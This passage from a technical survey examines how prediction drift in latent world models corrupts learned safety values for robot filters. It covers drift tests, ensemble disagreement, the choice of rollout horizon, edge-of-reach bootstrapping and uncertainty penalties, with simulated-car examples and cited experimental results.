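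The condition is hard to meet for expanding dynamics. A discount factor of 0.995 requires L to be below about 1.005, and 0.9999 requires it to be below about 1.0001. With L = 1.1, γ would have to be below 0.91, which corresponds to an average episode of about 11 steps. The paper acknowledges that its assumptions may not hold in a latent space and uses the result to justify a smoother margin. A smooth margin cannot remove steepness in the safety value that comes from the physics. For example, two blocks on either side of their balance point can have nearly the same margin now, even though one will stand and the other will fall.

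A margin trained as a classifier is often very steep at the failure boundary, because its loss does not control how quickly the score changes between the thresholds −δ and δ. The paper's baseline used δ = 0.75, which allows a jump of 1.5 between neighbouring states. On 100 simulated drives past two obstacles, the largest change in the margin in one 0.1-second step averaged 1.2.

To smooth the margin, Nakamura and colleagues added a gradient penalty, a training term that keeps the slope close to a small chosen number. They applied it at random points on straight lines between safe and failed latent states. A second term pushed safe states to score higher than failed ones, and the original loss, with δ set to zero, kept the boundary at zero. The method needed no new labels and reduced the largest change per step from an average of 1.2 to 0.17.

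Smoothing the margin can make it easier to catch a trajectory that drift has wrongly made look safe, although drift can still carry trajectories across the boundary. Suppose the real car cuts 2 cm into an obstacle, but 5 cm of drift makes it appear to clear the obstacle by 3 cm. A classifier margin that jumps to +0.75 gives this path a value of about 0.64 after the usual tanh, which keeps values between −1 and 1. A filter that intervenes below 0.2 would let the car continue. If the margin instead rises by 1 per metre, the path's value is only +0.03 and the filter would intervene. However, with this margin the filter would also reject safe paths that come within about 20 cm of the obstacle.

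With the smoother margin, false safes rose from 0.63% to 1.0% of the states on the test drives, while false unsafes fell from 2.5% to 0.60%. In 100 filtered drives, the car had no collisions with the smooth margin and three with the classifier margin, too small a difference to settle which is safer. The goal of the experiments was gentler interventions, and they did not measure how much smoothing reduces the value error caused by drift. The penalty also acts only between recorded latent states, so a drifted rollout may leave that region and reach places where the margin is still steep.

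### Targets reached only in imagination

A reach-avoid value can also be wrong because the imagined robot may reach a target that the real robot misses. For a fixed sequence of actions, the value is the highest score over all possible arrival times, where the score for time t is the lower of the target margin at t and the worst failure margin up to t. Over a finite rollout, the error in this value is at most the largest drift times the maximum slope of the steeper margin.

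However, taking the maximum over arrival times makes false successes easier. In the avoid-only problem, a false success requires every unsafe step to look safe. In the reach-avoid problem, one step that falsely appears to be inside the target can be enough, if the path up to it also looks safe. If each of 25 steps independently had a 1% chance of such an error, the chance of at least one would be 22%. Real errors are correlated, so this figure is only an illustration.

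The target also lies at the end of the route, where drift has had the most time to grow. If the car has to reach a parking space behind the obstacle but misses the space by 10 cm, a drift of 10 cm can put the imagined car inside it. The reach-avoid value does not depend on anything after arrival, so it stays positive even if the real car later hits a wall. Bootstrapping then propagates this false positive value back to every state with an apparently safe route to the same point.

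Requiring the imagined car to stay in the space for several steps would remove isolated false arrivals. It would not help if the whole imagined path were shifted by 10 cm, because the car would then appear to park in the space and stay there.

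## Measuring drift, and how much has been found

The bounds on drift and value error depend on the one-step error outside the training data, the stretching factor L and the steepness of the margin. Nobody knows these constants for a trained world model. An engineer can instead measure drift directly by replaying recorded actions in imagination and comparing the imagined states with the recorded ones.

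### The drift test

The test needs real trajectories that played no part in training the world model, the margin network or the critic.

1. Choose starting points in these trajectories and encode the frames up to each one. A recurrent model needs several frames to fill its memory. In *SmallWorlds*, a benchmark of simple physical tasks, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) gave every model ten real steps before it began to imagine.
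2. Run the transition model on the recorded actions, with no further observations, for at least as many steps as the rollouts used in safety training (25 for the car).
3. Encode the recorded frames too, and compute the distance between predicted and inferred latents after k = 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps and at the end. Divide it by the average distance between frames from unrelated trajectories, so that a drift of 1 means the model has lost track of the real state.
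4. Apply the margin network to both latents and count how often the signs differ. Keep failures that look safe apart from safe states that look like failures.
5. Apply the critic to both latents and record the change in V, including how often its sign changes.
6. Report all of this separately for trajectories that end in failure and for those that stay safe.
7. Repeat the test with actions from the learned safety policy.

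The sixth step matters because failures are usually rare. If 50 of 1,000 test rollouts end in failure and 20 of those look safe in imagination, the overall error rate is 2%, but the model has missed 40% of the failures.

The change in V shows how far drift moves the value, but not whether the value was right to begin with, because the critic learned from the same world model. Finding errors in the value requires comparing it with real outcomes or an exact value.

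A drift curve is easier to judge next to a simple baseline, such as a model that predicts no movement. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, count an imagined video as divergent if it matches the real frames no better than a repeat of the last real frame would. They note that this baseline can be surprisingly strong. Models that sample their predictions also have a minimum level of drift, which can be estimated by encoding the same frame twice with different samples and comparing the results.

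Average error can hide a few badly wrong rollouts, which can make unsafe states look safe even when the median error is low. It is therefore useful to plot high percentiles as well as the median, as Lambert and colleagues did with the 65th and 95th. When the model samples its predictions, each starting point also needs several rollouts. In *Biased Dreams*, a study of recurrent world models, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) ran ten from each.

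The set of starting points should be the same for every k. A start five steps before the end of a recording has no real frame to compare with at step 10, so it drops out. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) had 394 usable starts for targets up to five steps ahead but only 212 for targets 20 steps ahead. If recordings stop at the moment of failure, the starts closest to failure are missing from the results for large k, and the model may seem to improve as k grows.

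Some researchers also translate latents back into physical quantities. Alrasheed and colleagues fitted a simple regression that reads object positions from the latent state, and reported the error in millimetres. They counted only transitions in which the object moved more than 5 mm, because any model would score well on motionless objects. Such figures include the regression's own error, but they show whether a latent drift of 0.1 comes from mispredicting a shadow or the distance to an obstacle.

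### Recorded actions and the safety policy's actions

Recorded actions tend to understate the drift in safety training. Take the world model that turns the car at 1.5 radians per second instead of 1.25. On a straight drive this error has no effect. If the recorded driver chose left, right or straight at random at every step, left and right errors would largely cancel. A safety policy that avoids an obstacle holds the same turn for many steps, and the errors add up. Elementary geometry gives these position errors:

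| Steps | Random steering (typical) | Constant full turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 cm | 0.03 cm |
| 5 | 0.3 cm | 0.8 cm |
| 10 | 0.9 cm | 3.1 cm |
| 20 | 2.6 cm | 11.8 cm |
| 25 | 3.7 cm | 17.9 cm |

The one-step errors are the same, but after 25 steps the drift is nearly five times as large under the safety policy as on the recorded drives. Testing on the recorded drives alone would make 25-step rollouts look fairly harmless.

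The engineer can let the safety policy choose actions from imagined states, as it does in training, and then run the same actions in a simulator from the same starting state. Berger and colleagues used this method for rollouts of 50 steps. Restoring an exact starting state is rarely possible on a physical robot, so the engineer can instead let the safety policy drive the robot first and then replay the recorded actions in imagination. This version misses part of the problem, because the policy responded to real states and could not exploit favourable errors in the model.

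Replay can also overstate drift, because the actions are fixed and can't correct the imagined car's course after a random error. Berger and colleagues found that replayed actions tend to stop fitting the imagined state, so the model encounters unfamiliar combinations of state and action. Measuring drift while the policy chooses actions from imagined states is better for judging a safety value, because the critic learns from rollouts of that kind.

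### Errors that latent distance can miss

A small average distance can hide a large local error. If the latent state describes an image as 256 patches and the gripper occupies four of them, a drift of 1 in those four and none elsewhere averages to 0.016. *MEND* (2026), a method for finding and correcting false predictions in latent world models, therefore examines individual patches. Its developers found that such errors become more concentrated as they grow. It is useful to check the margin's sign as well as the distance because the margin network may depend heavily on the few patches that matter.

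*MEND* also distinguishes states that no action could produce, such as one where the robot has passed through a wall, from states that are possible but do not follow from the chosen action. If a car turns right and the model predicts the result of a left turn, the imagined image looks ordinary, so detecting the mistake requires a comparison with the real outcome or a check that takes the action into account.

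Some models hardly respond to actions. Hansen and Wang test for this by shuffling the actions among unrelated examples and measuring how much the one-step prediction error rises. If it rises by less than 10%, they classify the model as ignoring actions. Such a model might still pass a drift test on recordings where the next movement is easy to guess from the previous frames. But it would be useless for learning a safety value, because it would predict the same future for every action, and taking the maximum over actions would not identify the best escape.

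The drift test also cannot detect errors in the encoder, because it treats the encoder's output as the truth. Hansen and Wang describe a model that received an image of an unfamiliar maze and reconstructed the walls of a maze from its training data, with the agent and the goal in the correct places. If every later prediction were consistent with this wrong maze, the measured drift would be small.

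In experiments on ten unfamiliar tasks, they collected 50 trajectories per task with random actions and retrained only the transition model. On a standard scale of image fidelity, its predicted videos were still 11.3 decibels worse than repeating the last frame. After they also retrained the encoder and decoder, the predictions were 2.7 decibels better than repeating the last frame. Most of the original error therefore came from the representation of the scene. For safety values, *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* offers a separate check on the encoder. It groups similar latents and actions and counts the safe transitions that share a group with an unsafe one.

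### How fast error grew in experiments

Lambert and colleagues found that the physical system mattered most for error growth. They also varied the size of their simulated linear system from 3 to 81 state variables. Error rose quickly when they let amplification increase with system size. When they limited amplification, larger systems had more initial error, but the error did not grow faster along the rollout. Noise also raised the overall level of error without making predictions diverge sooner.

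One study compared several kinds of neural network in simulations of a pole on a cart, a robot arm and a quadrotor, and found that no type was consistently the most accurate. It also used recordings from two real robots, a 27-gram quadrotor and a walking four-legged robot. The quadrotor's flights lasted one to five seconds, and most ended with loss of control or a crash into a wall. For the quadrotor, a model trained on data with a lower control frequency was more accurate at the same number of steps, even though each step covered more time. Drift tests should therefore state the horizon in seconds as well as steps.

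The error often levelled off, but Lambert and colleagues report that by then it had usually made the predictions useless for control, so a plateau is reassuring only if the error is also low. All these models predicted physical states such as angles and velocities. The results are therefore a reason to be wary of unstable motion in latent models too, but they can't be used to estimate the error of any particular filter.

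*SmallWorlds* shows how misleading the shape of a curve can be. Li and colleagues trained four kinds of world model on the same randomly collected episodes and had them predict 90 steps without observations. The models were a recurrent state-space model (the type used for the car filter), a transformer, a model called MoSim that learns equations of motion, and Diffusion Forcing, which generates future states by removing noise from them. All four received complete physical or game states instead of images. The table gives the mean squared error over the 90 steps for four of the tasks, each on its own scale:

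| Model | Spinning object | Circular motion | Rotating object | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 341.6 | 0.823 | 0.084 | 1,095 |
| Transformer | 64.1 | 0.978 | 0.023 | 546 |
| MoSim | 0.632 | 0.0012 | 0.00000013 | 2,684 |
| Diffusion Forcing | 2.32 | 0.018 | 0.0012 | 333 |

Li and colleagues plotted error against horizon for three tasks. MoSim's error grew exponentially in all three, while the other models' errors changed less. MoSim was still by far the most accurate over 90 steps on the three physical tasks in the table, because its initial error was so small. Li and colleagues suggest that the other models gradually lose information about the specific trajectory, so their predictions come to reflect how the system generally behaves. On the spinning task, the error decreased over time, probably because friction brought the object to rest, which made its state easy to predict.

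The recurrent model was the worst or second worst in every column. This is a reason to test such models carefully before using them for long safety rollouts. It does not prove that the car filter drifts more than it would with another design, because the benchmark models had no images to encode and were trained on random actions.

Video benchmarks often do not measure drift. The default evaluation in *Nano World Models* (Huang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026), an open-source toolkit for video prediction, gives the model one real frame and scores the next three. Its image-quality scores are of little use for estimating drift after 25 steps. One of them compares the overall distribution of generated frames with that of real frames, so a rollout that jumps to a familiar but wrong scene could still score well.

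### Separating drift from other causes of failure

Poor decisions over long horizons do not prove that the world model drifted. Alrasheed and colleagues tested a planner that controlled a simulated robot arm in 16 manipulation tasks. It imagined many five-step action sequences and chose the one whose states came closest to a target. When they replaced the planner's learned model with the real simulator, which made its predictions perfect, success fell from 92% with targets five steps ahead to 41% with targets 20 steps ahead. With the learned model, success at 20 steps was 40%.

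The cause was the planner's scoring rule, not prediction error. A good action sequence may first have to move the gripper away from the target, and a planner that looks only five steps ahead scores that detour poorly. A safety value does not minimise distance to a target, and its critic accounts for events beyond the rollout. But an engineer could still make the same mistake by blaming drift for a false safe that came from the margin network or the critic.

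The learned planner scored candidates by comparing latent states, while the simulator-based planner compared true positions, so the comparison does not isolate prediction error. On eight of the tasks with targets 20 steps away, the simulator-based planner, which had perfect predictions, succeeded in 3.8% of episodes when looking five steps ahead, against 16.9% for the learned planner. With 20-step rollouts and the same number of candidate sequences, the simulator-based planner succeeded in 55.0% and the learned planner in 36.9%. Drift may account for some of the gap at 20 steps, but the experiment cannot show how much.

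A cleaner substitution for a safety filter would keep the encoder, margin network and critic training unchanged. At every step of a training rollout, the simulator would execute the action, and the encoder's output for the resulting image would replace the predicted latent. Any difference between the safety values learned with and without the substitution would then come from the transition model.

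Another experiment by Alrasheed and colleagues comes closer to measuring how much drift lowers success. They gave their planner an image of the completed task and had it plan 30 steps ahead. In one version it received a new observation after every step, while in the other it received only the first observation and continued from its own predictions for up to 100 steps. The success rate was 52% with new observations and 36% without them. The planner, score and model were the same in both versions, so the 16-point difference reflects the loss of correction by new observations.

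The predictions retained some useful information despite drift. In a separate test, the model was used to identify which of 16 action sequences had produced a recorded future. Its accuracy rose as the future moved further away, provided that the imagined rollout extended all the way to it. The alternatives were random, and the consequences of different actions become more distinct with time. The problem may be harder for a safety critic near the boundary, where one turn can lead to a near miss and a similar one to a collision.

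Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation. Alrasheed and colleagues also tested how well models ranked recorded actions on 2,958 real robot episodes, using five-step rollouts. The ranking was reliable only for targets up to five frames (one second) ahead, and some models fell short of the required accuracy at every distance. No robot acted on these predictions, and the recordings had no success or failure labels.

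### Why low disagreement does not mean low drift

Measuring drift requires comparing the imagined future with the real one, which is unavailable for most states visited in imagination. Researchers therefore look for warning signs in the model itself. The most common is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately to make the same prediction. Disagreement means the input is probably unlike the networks' training data. Seo and colleagues based their uncertainty-aware filter on this principle.

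Hansen and Wang found strong correlations between three internal signals and rollout error. Their model has 350 million parameters and learned from 200 simulated control tasks. They tested it on 9,000 new video sequences of 24 frames each. The signals were:

- how much a predicted latent changes when the model decodes it into an image and encodes it again;
- how much the prediction shifts during the later stages of its computation;
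- how much predictions differ between runs with different random noise.

Each signal, adjusted for the amount of motion in the scene, had a correlation of about 0.80 with the error of the imagined video. The paper argues that errors concentrate where training data are sparse. As evidence, it reports that sampling the training tasks more evenly improved both the signals and the rollout error.

A correlation between a signal and error across sequences shows that the signal can pick out difficult scenes or tasks, but not that it rises as error accumulates within a single rollout. *Biased Dreams* tested for such a rise and did not find one.

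Berger and colleagues trained recurrent world models on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart and controlling three bodies that walk, run or hop. They trained five models for each task, and for each model an ensemble of five networks that predicted one step ahead. They chose the starting states where the ensemble's predictions disagreed least and most, then let the policy act in imagination for 50 steps. To measure the true error, they ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the resulting body positions with the imagined ones.

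The position error grew in rollouts from familiar starts, while disagreement stayed low. In rollouts from unfamiliar starts, disagreement began high but soon fell to the same low level, even though the error kept growing. Part of this fall might be regression to the mean, since the unfamiliar starts were chosen for their unusually high disagreement. But that cannot explain why disagreement stayed low as the error grew from familiar starts.

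Berger and colleagues attribute the pattern to attractors, regions of the latent space that the training data covers well and towards which the model pulls its predictions. Once a rollout enters such a region, all five networks predict what usually happens next and agree, whether or not the real body would be there. By contrast, when a comparable model that worked with physical states began from an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement rose with the error. The evidence for attractors is weaker than the evidence for the mismatch because it rests on two-dimensional plots of selected rollouts, and Berger and colleagues describe the effect as an observation.

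The same mechanism made the imagined car jump from the forbidden rectangle to a familiar place, but it can also act gradually. A single large jump may cause disagreement when it happens. If many small errors move the rollout towards familiar states, disagreement may stay below the alarm threshold at every step.

The imagined rollouts also overestimated rewards, although the models' reward estimates were accurate when they received a new observation before every prediction. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar regions the rollouts drifted towards coincided with successful behaviour, because the training data came from a policy that was learning to earn rewards. Safety filters usually learn from a fixed dataset, so the direction of the bias would depend on what the dataset contains. If it were mostly uneventful driving, rollouts would drift mostly towards safe states, and unsafe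 states would be wrongly judged safe. If it included many crashes, some rollouts could drift towards failures instead.

Of the general studies, *Biased Dreams* is probably the most relevant to latent safety values. Like the car filter, it used images, recurrent models and actions chosen in imagination. But its policy maximised a sum of rewards, so the size of the overestimate does not carry over to a value based on the worst margin.

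Ensemble disagreement can also miss a large error at the first step. Cao and Bansal mapped disagreement across the car's positions and headings in their slippery-zone experiment. It was low everywhere, including inside the zone, because all the networks had learned the normal speed and so made the same wrong prediction. The distance between predicted and inferred latents, which depends on a real observation, rose when the car entered the zone.

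### The missing link between drift and value error

No published safety paper appears to plot drift after k steps against the resulting error in the safety value. The closest studies measure only part of this relationship. Cao and Bansal record one-step errors while a car is driving and show that it crashes with unadjusted filters, but do not track the errors along imagined rollouts. Seo and colleagues report the world model's loss together with failure rates. Nakamura and colleagues compare a latent safety value with one learned from exact states, but do not measure drift in the rollouts used to train the latent value.

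*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* cites a theoretical result by Lutkus and colleagues for a related type of filter, which uses barrier functions to certify that a system will remain in a safe set. A barrier function learned in latent space protects the real system if it keeps a margin from the unsafe set proportional to the latent model's largest one-step error. The guarantee depends on the largest error over a whole region of states, but a drift test on sampled trajectories can only give a lower bound on that error.

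The simulated car would be suitable for measuring how drift affects value error. Its state is two coordinates and a heading, so classical reachability methods can compute the exact value. An experimenter could train several world models with different amounts of drift, train a critic in each, and compare each critic with the exact value. If the models shared one encoder and margin network, differences in value error would come from the transition models and training randomness, and repeated training runs would show how much comes from randomness.

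## Choosing how long to imagine

The imagination horizon H is an engineer's most direct control over drift. A short horizon keeps imagined states close to recorded ones. But if it is too short, the rollouts may leave out the last steps before a failure, and the critic may never learn the value of the final state before each restart.

### Published lengths

Latent filters with a known time step imagine between one and two seconds ahead:

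| Task | Source | Steps | Time imagined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with one obstacle | Nakamura and colleagues | 25 | 1.25 s |
| Car with gaps in its data | Seo and colleagues | 20 | 1.0 s |
| Car with a failure chosen at run time | *AnySafe* | 30 | 1.5 s |
| Arm sweeping objects across a table | *AnySafe* | 30 | 2.0 s |

Nakamura and colleagues do not report an imagination horizon for their robot arm experiments. *AnySafe* lists a horizon of 30 steps among its training settings without giving a reason. The filter by Tabbara and colleagues, which takes its safety rule from a written instruction, has no imagination horizon because they did not train its critic on imagined rollouts.

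These numbers are chosen settings, and no paper in the table compares the same filter trained with several lengths. Such a comparison would take fairly little compute, because the world model stays fixed and only the critic needs retraining. For the car, the critic is a small network that Seo and colleagues trained for 50,000 iterations.

Rollout length also affects the variety of the training data. The transition store in that experiment held 20,000 entries, enough for 1,000 rollouts of 20 steps or 4,000 rollouts of five steps, each from a different starting point. Longer rollouts produce more states far from the recordings, but from fewer starting points.

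### The shortest useful rollout

A critic can learn about a failure only if the stored transitions include it. These transitions must also cover every stage of the approach to that failure, because each backup carries the negative value back by only one step. The minimum rollout length H therefore depends on how long the approach lasts and how much of it the recordings already cover.

The simulated car allows an exact calculation. On its tightest turn, the car just misses the obstacle if the centre of its turning circle is 1.3 m from the obstacle's centre, which is the sum of the two radii (0.8 m and 0.5 m). For a car heading straight at the obstacle, Pythagoras' theorem gives the last point of escape:

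√(1.3² − 0.8²) ≈ 1.02 m from the obstacle's centre

If a car heading straight for the obstacle starts its tightest turn just past the last point of escape, it turns through about 0.91 radians before touching the obstacle. At 1.25 radians per second, this takes 0.73 seconds, or 15 steps of 0.05 seconds. A car that approaches off-centre and turns just too late to escape touches the obstacle sooner, so 15 steps is the longest case. A 25-step rollout that starts at the last point of escape therefore includes the whole approach, with ten steps to spare.

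The approach can take longer with a different failure region, such as the two forbidden strips in the experiment by Seo and colleagues. A car heading straight for a strip has to turn through a right angle to avoid it, so it must start turning at least 0.8 m away. If it starts just too late, a car making its tightest turn reaches the strip in about 1.26 seconds, or 26 steps. Their rollouts lasted only 20 steps, but the best version of their filter still classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe states correctly. One rollout does not have to contain the whole approach if other rollouts cover the rest, because the critic bootstraps.

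But some rollout has to reach the failure for the critic to learn about it. In their version with the round obstacle, 1,000 of the 1,050 training drives never entered a doomed state. Suppose an imagined rollout starts from one of these drives, at the last point of escape and facing the obstacle. Even driving straight, the car needs 11 steps to reach the obstacle and is still 12 cm away after eight. Eight-step rollouts from such starts would contain no failures, so the critic would have to learn about collisions from rollouts that start in the other 50 drives.

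For tasks without equations, the engineer can use recorded failures to estimate the length of the approach, counting from the last frame where recovery still looks possible to the first frame labelled as a failure. In the sequence where two blocks toppled, the safety value turned negative 14 steps before the margin did, which suggests a minimum H similar to the car's. One sequence is too few to set H, however, and because the slower failures matter most, the 95th percentile over many recorded failures would be safer than the average.

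### The longest trustworthy rollout

The upper limit on rollout length comes from the drift test's two safety measures: how often failures look safe after k steps, and how much the critic's value changes. Latent distance alone does not provide a natural cutoff.

The filter's intervention threshold, such as the 0.1 that Seo and colleagues used for the block task, is a reasonable tolerance. A doomed state has a true value below zero, so the filter still intervenes if drift raises that value by less than the threshold. The engineer can therefore look for the largest k at which the change in value stays below the threshold in, say, 95% of the trajectories that end in failure. This test covers only drift, so some of the threshold should remain for the critic's own errors.

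The actions used in the test should resemble those of the safety policy. For the world model that turns the car too sharply, suppose position errors up to 5 cm are acceptable. With random steering, the error would typically stay within 5 cm for all 25 steps, but under a constant full turn it passes 5 cm at step 13, so imagined rollouts should be limited to 12 steps.

A single limit may also not suit every situation. If an arm's world model is accurate for 40 steps while the gripper moves through empty space but only 10 after it touches a block, a limit of 40 adds bad predictions to the store, while a limit of 10 leaves out good ones. The engineer can check for this by grouping the drift test results by the situation at the start of each rollout.

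### When the limits cross

With the faulty turning rate, the upper limit is 12 steps, but the approach can take 15. A compromise such as 14 would satisfy neither limit. A better first response is to start some rollouts later in the approach. A rollout that begins eight steps after the last point of escape needs only seven more to reach the obstacle, and its position error is then about 1.5 cm.

Starting short rollouts from real states has a longer history in reinforcement learning. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) called these branched rollouts in *When to Trust Your Model*. Earlier methods often imagined whole episodes from the task's initial state, so they reached the late parts of an episode only after many predictions. In a branched rollout, the model starts from any recorded state and predicts k steps. The steps before that state were recorded rather than predicted, so only the branch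 contains model error.

*When to Trust Your Model* gives a performance guarantee that depends on k, the number of steps in each imagined rollout. Under a worst-case estimate of how much the model's accuracy falls as the policy changes, the guarantee is best at k = 0, meaning no imagination at all. The measured fall in accuracy was small enough to justify a positive k. The experiments used single-step rollouts in some simulated movement tasks and lengthened them during training in others, for example from 1 to 15 steps for a hopping robot.

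Their agent kept collecting real data with its latest policy, so the starting points for its rollouts changed as the policy did. A latent safety filter is usually trained on a fixed dataset. If the safety policy learns to steer into situations missing from that dataset, rollouts can't start there, and only longer ones can reach them.

Random selection may rarely choose the late stages of failure, even when the dataset contains them. For a filter that protects a real tower of blocks, Seo and colleagues collected 720 trajectories, of which 90 were failures. If all trajectories were equally long and failure was already unavoidable for the last 15% of each failed one, fewer than 2% of random starts would fall in that phase. Choosing starts more often from the last seconds before a labelled failure would correct this without new data. It would change how often the critic trained on each state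 but not the state's correct value, because the transitions would stay the same.

A recorded start must also include the earlier frames that the model needs. Starting a recurrent model from one image, with its memory empty, can introduce an error before the first prediction.

If the recordings contain no late stages, the choices are to collect some, improve the world model, or treat the region as unsafe. Collecting them on a physical robot means causing failures or near-failures, though some failures do little harm. In the bag-of-sweets experiment, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets on the table. But starting rollouts from late stages does not correct a systematic error such as the wrong turning rate, because the critic still bootstraps through the same model.

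### The state at the cut

The last transition of a 25-step rollout leads from the imagined state at step 24 to the one at step 25. The critic updates its value for the first state using its value for the second. But no stored transition starts from the state at step 25, because the rollout ends there. Unless another rollout passes through a similar state, the critic never receives a target for the state at step 25, and its value for that state is whatever the network happens to output.

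The maximum over actions makes this worse. Suppose the car's three actions at such a state have untrained values that are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. The backup takes the highest, so the state has a 7 in 8 chance of counting as safe, whatever its true value. The real chance is lower because the outputs of one network are correlated, but the bias is still toward counting the state as safe.

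Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe this fault in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Offline means the agent learns from a fixed dataset, as latent safety filters usually do. An edge-of-reach state is one that truncated rollouts reach only at their last step. To separate this fault from prediction error, they replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and kept the rollouts short. Existing methods then failed completely because the agents' value estimates became far too high, whereas performance should have improved if prediction error had been the main problem.

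Their result is a serious warning for safety filters, but it does not carry over exactly. Their agents maximised a sum of rewards, where an overestimate can pass from state to state and grow without limit. The safety backup never sets a target above the state's own margin, so the value cannot grow without limit, but it can still have the wrong sign. For example, if a doomed state has a margin of +0.3 and leads to a cut-off state with an arbitrary value of +0.5, its target is about +0.3 and the filter treats it as safe.

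How often this happens depends on how much the rollouts overlap. One transition in 25 ends at a cut when H is 25, one in eight when H is 8, and every transition when H is 1. But the car's recorded drives cover most of the square, so a state at step 25 of one rollout usually resembles an early state of another. The main exceptions lie outside the square, where the recordings stop and the imagined car may continue for up to 1.25 m, but a high value does no harm there because there are no obstacles.

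The risk is greater for a robot arm. Suppose a 30-step rollout ends just as two blocks begin to tip. The blocks have not fallen, so the margin is still positive. If few recordings contain blocks in that position, the critic may never learn that failure is unavoidable from there. If it assigns the state too high a value, the push that caused the tipping looks acceptable.

### Bootstrapping or ending at the cut

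One way to avoid this unknown value is to treat the cut as the end of the episode, so that the target for the last transition contains only the state's own margin. But the transitions that Seo and colleagues and *AnySafe* describe contain no marker for the end of a rollout, so the critic bootstraps at the cut as it does everywhere else.

Treating the cut as an end replaces the unknown value with a false statement: that nothing bad can happen afterwards. The size of the resulting error is easy to estimate when a state is equally likely to appear at any step of a rollout. With H = 25, one target in 25 contains only the current margin, and the other 24 contain the usual backup. On average, the critic therefore learns from

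V(z) = (1/25) ℓ(z) + (24/25) min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

This is the discounted safety backup with a discount factor of 0.96, even if the engineer set γ to 0.9999. For H = 8, the factor is 0.875.

Such a low factor can change the sign of the value. A car facing the obstacle from 1.00 m away has just become unable to avoid it, and its true value is about −0.02. If cuts count as ends and H is 25, the same full turn gives it a value of about +0.13, because the large margins early in the turn outweigh the slight collision 14 steps later. From 0.75 m away, the value rises from −0.16 to about −0.08 but stays negative. Treating cuts as ends therefore marks some unsafe states as safe just inside the boundary of the unsafe set, where the filter most needs to be accurate.

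Bootstrapping is the better default, provided that the critic has learned something about the states at the cut. Several measures make this more likely:

- **Limit the value at the cut by its margin.** The margin network can score the cut-off state even if the critic has never trained on it. A true safety value cannot exceed the state's margin, so replacing Q(ẑ′, a′) with the lower of Q(ẑ′, a′) and ℓ(ẑ′) is always justified. It prevents a state that has already failed from counting as safe, but it does not help with a doomed state that still looks safe.
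- **Vary the rollout length.** If some rollouts stop after 15 steps and others after 25, a state that ends one rollout may be in the middle of another. States that only the longest rollouts reach remain a problem.
- **Add recorded transitions.** The encoder can turn consecutive recorded frames into transitions with real next states. Recorded failures then give the critic direct training on the late stages.
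- **Use several critics and take the lowest value.** Sims and colleagues base their own remedy on this. Critics that have trained on a state tend to agree about it, while their outputs for an untrained state differ, so the minimum is low. In a safety filter, this could cause unnecessary interventions in safe but rarely visited places.

An engineer can also check for the fault directly by continuing the rollouts from a sample of cut-off states for another H steps with the safety policy, then comparing the worst margin with the value the critic assigned at the cut. If the critic assigned +0.5 and the margin falls to −0.3, the value at the cut may be too high. Drift in the continuation could also cause the difference, so repeating the test in a simulator would be more conclusive. If the gap is small for states at step 10 but large for states at step 25, missing updates at the cut are a likely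 cause.

### Stopping when the model is unsure

Using a fixed rollout length H means assuming that the world model is equally reliable everywhere. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2024) criticises this assumption and instead continues each rollout until the model's uncertainty becomes too high. Rollouts can then be long in familiar states and end early when they enter unfamiliar ones.

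*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a later method from the same group that also tracks the error accumulated since the start of the rollout, because 20 slightly uncertain steps may do more harm than one moderately uncertain step. The method also separates uncertainty from missing knowledge from randomness in the environment, which more training data would not remove.

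Stopping a rollout early is dangerous for a safety value if the critic then bootstraps as usual. The rollout stops where the model is least reliable, so most cut-off states would be unfamiliar and the critic would not have been trained on them. If a car drove into a region missing from the training data, for example, its rollout would be short and end in an arbitrary value. The stopping rule must therefore also specify how to value the state where the rollout stops.

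*MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020), a method for learning from fixed datasets, treats unknown transitions pessimistically. When a rollout reaches a state and action that the method's detector flags as unknown, the imagined episode moves to a final state with a large penalty. The safety equivalent would be to label the unknown transition as a failure.

Seo and colleagues use the same pessimism without stopping the rollout. If u is their ensemble's disagreement about a transition, the margin of the resulting state becomes

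min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ε is here the highest acceptable disagreement, not the one-step error, and κ is a positive scale factor. The new margin is negative if the state is a known failure or the transition is too uncertain.

Continuing the rollout is less risky here than it would be with a sum of rewards, because the safety value is the worst margin along the way and no later safe state can compensate for one penalised step. If the ensemble detects the imagined jump out of the forbidden rectangle, the jump no longer raises the value of driving into it. The update as written still has a gap, because the disagreement about the last transition is assigned to the cut-off state, whose margin never enters a target. Capping the cut-off state's value at its margin, as suggested above, would close that gap.

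They chose ε from held-out recordings (500 drives for the car). They took the 95th percentile of the disagreements within each drive, then set ε to the 95th percentile of those values across drives. This controls false alarms on familiar data but does not guarantee that the detector will flag unfamiliar data. The result was sensitive to the threshold. Raising ε by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states that the value classified correctly from 95% to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 raised that share only to 96% and cut the share of safe states classified correctly from 93% to 85%.

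In the simulated block task, this penalty prevented failures but left more attempts unfinished. Other versions of the filter put the trade-off in context:

| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Succeeded | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% | 0% |
| Conservative critic without uncertainty estimates (CQL) | 33% | 4% | 63% | 2% |
| Standard latent filter | 30% | 1% | 68% | 7% |
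| Penalty for missing knowledge | 20% | 8% | 72% | 38% |
| Penalty for total disagreement | 18% | 28% | 54% | 51% |

The penalty for missing knowledge improved both safety and success but led to far more interventions. The last version penalised disagreement, including the part due to randomness. It had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished. Separating missing knowledge from randomness therefore mattered more for finishing the task than for preventing failures.

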